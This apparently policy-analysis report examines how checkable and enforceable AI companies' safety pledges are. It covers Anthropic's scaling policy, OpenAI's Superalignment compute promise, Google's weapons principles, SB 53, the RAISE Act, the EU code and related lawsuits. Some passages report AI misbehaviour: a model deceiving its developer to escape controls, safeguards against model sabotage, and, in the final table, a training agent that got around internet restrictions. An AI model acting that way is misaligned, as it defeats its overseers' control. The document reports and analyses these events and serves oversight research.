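Anthropic had already been working on these, since most were also goals in its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed its misuse testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of bug bounties for its biological weapons safeguards. The company graded itself, but it had set the goal and the method in advance, when it had only "moderate confidence" of success, so meeting the goal is better evidence of effort than meeting one written afterwards.

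The policy does not set a deadline for the whole list or require Anthropic to stop training if it falls behind. The much stricter version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, designed to protect models from theft by states, once AI could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic would have had to put that security in place, pause, or argue that a rival's conduct justified an exception. In November 2026, the company could instead continue as before while it was, in its own words, "evaluating the implications".

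It is unclear whether all the remaining conditions apply. The compulsory outside review and the two commitments to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November the company reached its conclusion about the pace of progress and expected future models, but maintained that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Read literally, this could mean that no existing model is highly capable and that the compulsory review can wait. But the appendix on competitors also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so an expected model could trigger a delay if the conditions about rivals were met.

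Anthropic can resolve the ambiguity in either direction, and the next Risk Report should show which it chose. The main thing to look for is a review under the policy's terms for compulsory reviews, which require reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish what they like. Earlier reviews were on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

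## Whether outsiders can see a breach

Anthropic has promised to publish its Risk Reports, so outsiders will at least get a regular account of how it applies its own thresholds. Many pledges come with no such report. Users, staff and regulators can react only to a breach they know about, so a company that quietly stops keeping a pledge may pay nothing for it. The inequality at the start can include this if the whole cost of breaking a pledge is multiplied by q, the chance that outsiders find out:

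$$G > q\,(pF + X + R)$$

Here q is the chance that outsiders learn of a breach, and p becomes the chance of enforcement once they do. In the invented case where a contract preserved the pledge, breaking it would have gained the company 45 and cost it 49. A new software licence is public, so q is close to 1. But if the same figures applied to a promise about an internal budget, the company would keep it only if q was above 45/49, or about 92%.

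### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that, over four years, it would spend on this problem a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It also used the announcement to invite machine learning researchers to apply for jobs.

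The promise sounds precise, but OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, how it would count the 20%, or when it would report on progress. Even the team didn't know what it was owed. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the computing power secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the three readings look like this:

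| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. Senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

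If that share refers to the computing power of July 2023, OpenAI broke its promise on the first reading and was behind schedule on the second. It was on schedule on the third reading, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The refused requests are good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as a priority, but they cannot prove a breach because the pledge's wording is too loose.

In summer 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its pledge to devote computing power to safety research. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI to state the percentage it was devoting only if it did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so it did not have to give a percentage. It added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

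OpenAI was partly right about that. The announcement called the new team the company's main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. However, OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT, as separate. If it later counted product safety towards the 20%, it stretched the promise well beyond its original wording. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because OpenAI has not published the accounts.

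The senators also asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, while the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, and the difference grows every year. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its capacity annually, its capacity would total 1,500 units over four years. The 20 units it owed on the second or third reading would be about 1.3% of that total. A legislator who remembers the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 15 times as much.

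Employees can see breaches like this long before anyone else, but they may not be free to report them. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman said he had not known about that clause and that the company had never used it. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Anyone assessing a pledge about a company's internal conduct should find out what the company's former staff are allowed to say.

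### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

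Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Reporters could see the change without a leak or a cooperative employee, because they could compare the new page with archived copies of the old one. They published the story the same day.

Google gave its reasons in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI, a more complex geopolitical situation, and how much the technology had changed since 2018. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. They said Google would keep its work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed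 its risks.

Google openly made a serious case for supplying democratic governments with good defensive technology, but its new standard is much harder to check than the old one. An outsider who learned that Google was building a weapon could have checked the project against the 2018 list. Under the 2025 principles, Google weighs each project itself and can approve the same weapon without contradicting its published text.

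Outsiders could easily monitor the wording of Google's old list, but not whether Google followed it. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, but outsiders could not see what the customer ran on Google's computers. Employees who doubted Google's claim protested in 2024, and Google fired about 50 people. The 2018 wording also covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, which leaves out most general-purpose cloud services.

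The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that once banned military applications and dropped their bans between 2024 and 2026. Nobody had the power to stop Google from withdrawing its promise, but because the wording was public, the withdrawal was obvious, and customers and employees had a clear warning on the day the promise ended.

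### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A promise to publish something when a model is released should be easier for outsiders to check than a promise about budgets or customers, because the release date is public. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had conducted.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. Within days anyone could use it for free, but Google had not published a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told the news site TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" release meant to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card (a document describing its capabilities and limits) once the model was generally available.

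Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the model came out, and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google defines release as general availability, which came in June. The report was early by that definition but late in the ordinary sense, because people had already used the model for weeks without it.

That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The accusation was hard to prove because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results. A firmer promise would require a company to publish them before anyone outside it, apart from testers, can use the model, so that it could not postpone the deadline by calling the release experimental.

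Even so, outsiders noticed the missing report within days, but took about ten months to learn that the Superalignment team had not received its promised computing power. Google had said it would publish a model card anyway, so the criticism may not have been the reason it did.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to check whether 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments, which they divided into 30 indicators. On each indicator, a company got one point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

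One indicator is based on a promise to empower "trust and safety teams". To get the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the team was empowered, so Adobe scored zero. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

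A company with a weak team and a well-written web page could therefore earn the point. The researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. Reporting like Kahn's could not have changed a score, even if it had concerned one of the White House commitments.

Companies could also get points despite contradictory behaviour. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments did not define what was enough.

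| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |
| Apple (lowest) | 4 | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53% |

The differences between the top scores are too small to mean much. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator, and Anthropic got four points by default on watermarking because it made no models that produce audio or images. Without those four indicators, it would have met 20 of 26, or 77%. The gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and the other ten companies is more informative. The members averaged 74% and the others 41%. The members may behave better, or they may just publish more.

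The wording of the promises made scoring difficult. Two researchers independently scored every indicator yes or no and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%). The whole team then discussed the rest. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree about a quarter of the time, a customer reading the commitments alone has little chance of knowing whether a company has kept them.

The study's average score for protecting model weights is 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in a table. Both averages are low, but silence is easiest to excuse on this commitment because a detailed public account of a company's defences could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators.

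Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a low score on the other seven is not evidence of a broken promise. The study's best-supported finding is that 15 to 17 months after most of the companies signed, an outsider using the companies' own documents could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

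For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven researchers and governance experts to judge nine companies, rather than counting documented steps. The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute included news reports and sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
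|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. A company can therefore publish a great deal and still look badly prepared to people who read what it publishes.

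Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. This is the most useful finding for judging pledges, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. It is more reliable than any of the grades because it doesn't depend on how strict a reviewer is.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' discretion. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades but kept each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether reviewers agreed on a C or were split between a B and a D. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were truthful.

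The institute campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that keeps all its own promises could still lose credit on the first indicator because it disagrees with the institute's policy.

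These two indicators probably did not decide the ranking. They are among ten on information sharing, which accounts for a sixth of the overall grade. If the reviewers had weighted the ten equally, the two together would have made up a thirtieth of the total:

$$\frac{2}{10}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{30}$$

The index and the White House study both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. Both relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. An investor can use either one to find companies that disclose very little, but not to check whether a high-scoring company is keeping its promises in private.

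### What makes a pledge checkable

OpenAI could have made its 2023 promise checkable by adding a few sentences that set a minimum number of chip-hours for alignment research in each quarter until July 2027. A fixed quantity would have avoided the argument about what the 20% was a percentage of, and quarterly deadlines would have let outsiders tell a late start from a broken promise. OpenAI would also have had to specify the type of chip, because a company can meet a chip-hour target with its oldest hardware.

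The promise also needed one named person accountable for it. According to Kahn, research chief Bob McGrew told the team its requests had failed, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. If OpenAI had made one executive sign a public statement each quarter, the senators would have known whom to question, and that executive would have had a personal reason to get the figure right.

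A signed figure can still be false, and a company has good reasons to keep some facts secret. Outside inspectors can help with both problems if they see the underlying records and the company cannot suppress their conclusions. METR's agreements with AI companies in 2026 differed a great deal in this respect:

| Review | What METR could examine | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a "railfree" version and its unedited reasoning | Its communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
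| Misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, October | The internal report only | It could veto or redact the review |
| AI research section of the same report, November | The private report and extensive internal data | It could redact non-public information |

The June agreement gave METR good access to the model but weak control over what it published. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation that OpenAI had a right of approval, so readers could take that into account. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and expected future reviews to have different terms.

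The November terms were better because, although Anthropic could remove evidence, METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. In its companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used that right to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew where they were relying on METR's judgement of evidence they could not check.

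OpenAI began a similar arrangement on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover secure on-site work, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The main test of the arrangement will come if an assessor wants to publish a damaging finding and OpenAI objects.

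## Whether a law stands behind the pledge

An outside assessor can expose a broken pledge, but only an authority with legal power can penalise the company for it. Legislators can create that power with a law that specifically covers such pledges, as California did when it required large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Without such a law, officials and private plaintiffs have to rely on general rules against misleading customers or investors.

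### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a fine. The developer still chooses most of its safeguards, but the state can fine it for ignoring the ones it has published.

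New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version largely follows California's law but adds a supervisory office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then comply with the Act in another way.

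| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; the framework duty applies only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories do so through a framework |
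| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026 |

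The code contains something close to a pause commitment. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set in advance. Anthropic signed the code, so it kept a version of the pause commitment in Europe after dropping its own in February 2026. The Seoul commitments also let each company set its own criteria, but under the code a regulator can ask to see them and question how the company applied them.

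The size of the fine makes a large difference. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $50 million by releasing a model before its promised safeguards were ready. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, so the company would still profit even if it was certain to be fined. The state would have to prove 50 violations to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it was above 50/600, or about 8%. These figures leave out the damage an official finding would do to the company's reputation, which in California may hurt it more than the fine.

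SB 53 also makes a breach more likely to come out. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general. But incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters' text. Legislators also removed a clause that would have required annual independent audits from 2030. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly reports on serious incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that these will anonymise and combine the information, so a customer may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

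The European code may give the public even less information to check. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objects in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the code mostly has companies give information to regulators and customers on request, and treats public disclosure as optional. The Commission may therefore be better informed than anyone in California.

### Attempts to override state law

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published that September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty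 of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The Senate version could restrain companies more than SB 53 does, because it would let the government block a model whether or not the company had made a pledge. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without an equivalent power would make safety frameworks voluntary again.

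A company can also challenge a state law in court, as xAI did with Colorado's law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law while xAI's request for an injunction was pending. In May, Colorado replaced it with a much narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. An assessor who relies on SB 53 or the RAISE Act should check for similar challenges.

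### The first alleged breach

OpenAI faced the first public accusation of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

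OpenAI disputed this, saying it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on indirect tests.

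Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rules before the release. This criticism is fair because a company interpreting its own promise during a product launch has a strong incentive to choose the reading that suits it. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty for the release is publicly known.

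SB 53 also might not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face that July if the attack only compromised computer systems. The law requires prompt reports of "critical safety incidents", but it counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also qualify if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

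The title page of the California Department of Justice's November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition law but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that are illegal under other statutes, so the state can use it to enforce those statutes. But leaving SB 53 off the title page suggests that the state did not want its case to depend on a new law that no court had interpreted.

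### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to make fewer of them or to word them loosely. Suppose a strict promise is worth $5 million in goodwill and there is a 40% chance that the company will later want to break it. If it would then face a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of making the promise is only

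$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$0.2\text{ million}$$

The company still has good reason to make the promise. If the possible fine were $600 million, the expected cost would be $120 million, and the company's lawyers would probably advise against making the promise. California's fines may be too small to make companies keep expensive promises, but that also means they should not discourage many companies from making promises.

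SB 53 reduces the risk further by letting a developer change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore respond to a market shock by openly withdrawing a promise, without paying a fine, so the law is better at preventing silent breaches than at making pledges last. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law at minimum requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

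Anthropic's documents offer a partial test of whether liability makes companies more cautious. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and could go beyond what the law required, and GovAI also notes that the two documents are separate. SB 53 therefore does not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, although a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks could still break the law.

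The split is consistent with the theory that companies limit what they can be sued for. It also has an innocent explanation, since a legal document, unlike a voluntary policy, has to cover the subjects listed in the statute. The compliance framework covered cyberattacks, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons, all of which version 3.0 of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy later removed, according to GovAI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes these dangers, so a company can't escape liability by leaving them out of its framework.

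Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law was responsible. The company gave other reasons, and it had already put its legal duties in a separate document, so it had less reason to fear a fine for breaking the commitment.

OpenAI adopted its ambiguous wording in April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53, so the wording was not a response to the law either. The law did make the ambiguity more useful, because OpenAI could cite the unclear wording when accused of a breach. Future revisions will be a better test of whether liability makes companies' commitments vaguer. If companies replace exact triggers with phrases such as "where appropriate" in their compliance frameworks but keep exact triggers in voluntary policies, liability is a likely reason.

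### Misleading customers and investors

General consumer law can make a company's public statement nearly binding. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. It settled the case and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Under this approach, a company can change a promise for the future but may not apply the change to people who have already relied on the old one.

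Safety pledges are harder to enforce this way, because few customers can show that a particular promise led them to buy an AI service. State attorneys general face less of this problem. If California proves that OpenAI misled the public about how it tested its models, the promise of safe testing will have had legal force even though no AI law required OpenAI to make it.

The penalties can also exceed those of SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows the state up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts can sometimes count each misled customer as a separate violation, so the total could be large for a company with as many customers as OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices law,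 in a suit that also names Altman personally. Neither case had produced a judgment by early December.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The complaint's deception claim is narrower, because it concerns OpenAI's statements about its own testing. Those statements could still be inaccurate even if other companies also lose control of their models.

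Statements to investors create a different kind of liability. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving it meant to deceive them. But courts often reject claims based on general statements of values because they assume investors do not rely on such statements. A company can also reduce its risk by warning investors that it may change its safety policies.

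Securities law therefore mainly encourages disclosure. Fear of misleading investors may be why Anthropic disclosed in its amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But investors sue for compensation when the share price falls, and keeping an expensive safety promise may lower the share price.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

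Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which would rule out most members of the public. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may therefore have a way to sue that customers lack.

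Winning would be much harder, because a judge would have to find that developing these models is an unfair business practice and then stop an industry that Congress and several states are still deciding how to regulate. The plaintiffs do not need to show that any of the five companies broke a pledge, so even a victory might do little to show whether pledges are enforceable.

The suit could also discourage chief executives from warning about extinction, because their warnings could become evidence in court. Similarly, a company that is liable for its framework has a reason to write a weaker one. If executives stopped giving warnings, outsiders would lose a source of information, since they often first learn about a danger from the people building the technology.

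### The June 2026 export-control order

The federal government restrained Anthropic without relying on a pledge. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The order expressly stated that it did not require licensing, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government created a licensing system in practice.

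Anthropic could not revise the order, or set it aside on the grounds that a rival was less careful, as it could with its own promises. The order also took effect at once, whereas the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to no public ruling ten months later.

But the restraint lasted only 19 days and depended on what the government wanted. It is also not evidence of whether Anthropic would have withheld the models by choice, so it should not count as a kept pledge. For customers, it showed that a company can suddenly lose the power to keep a model available, even when it fully intends to.

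## Pledges and restraints that held at a cost

The government imposed the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic, and a foundation had to fight to keep NATS open. But AI companies turned down gains by choice several times in 2026, though they had seldom promised to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic put its limits on military use in writing well before anyone tested them. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 with two main restrictions. The Pentagon could not use the company's Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

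In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

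The Pentagon held that a private contractor should not restrict military operations. Anthropic argued that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights and that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, so the limit on autonomous weapons may be less durable than the one on surveillance.

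Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because the Pentagon had designated it under two different statutes, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and she found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026).

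The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the other case, refused in April to suspend the second designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

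The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. A credible pledge can lose a company business, because a customer that believes a supplier will enforce its limits has a reason to buy elsewhere.

The contract was a small sacrifice. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* puts it at $200 million, about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that May. The designation threatened much more, because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars in business and reputation. But it had a reason to stress the harm in court, and Amodei had told customers in March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. By late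 July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called the company's position arguably the strongest of any AI laboratory.

The damage therefore proved bearable, but Anthropic could not have known that in February. Once it knew what the sanction was, it could have offered to accept the Pentagon's terms at any point in the following months, but it kept fighting. This is the clearest case in this field of a company keeping a written limit under heavy pressure. The pressure came from a customer that was also the government, and competitors mattered only because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

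Critics of military AI have less reason to admire Anthropic's wider record. The appeals court noted that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers and kept only these two prohibitions, which do not cover mass surveillance of people outside the United States or weapons that leave a person in control. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among the companies that dropped an earlier ban on military applications. Someone who relied on that ban would say that Anthropic withdrew most of its pledge and then stubbornly defended the rest.

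### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The restriction lasted until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

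No pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have required the company to restrict Mythos. It had removed cyberattacks from the policy in February, two months earlier. The decision to restrict Mythos is evidence of its managers' judgement at the time, and a customer could not have predicted it from the policy.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. It has not published an estimate of the lost revenue, and the publicity may have offset some of the loss, as it may have for OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The delay was risky because any competitor could have released a similar model first.

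The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. If rivals were following the trend, a two-month delay used up less than a third of Anthropic's lead. Restraint does much less competitive harm to a company in that position than to one whose rivals are weeks behind.

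Epoch AI's finding also weakens part of the case for Project Glasswing, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But the case for keeping the model from the public rests mostly on its ability to exploit flaws, for which the evidence was better. Attackers can do serious damage with known flaws that many organisations have not yet fixed.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. It described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about either pause comes from the company.

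| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking | An AI agent in training got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
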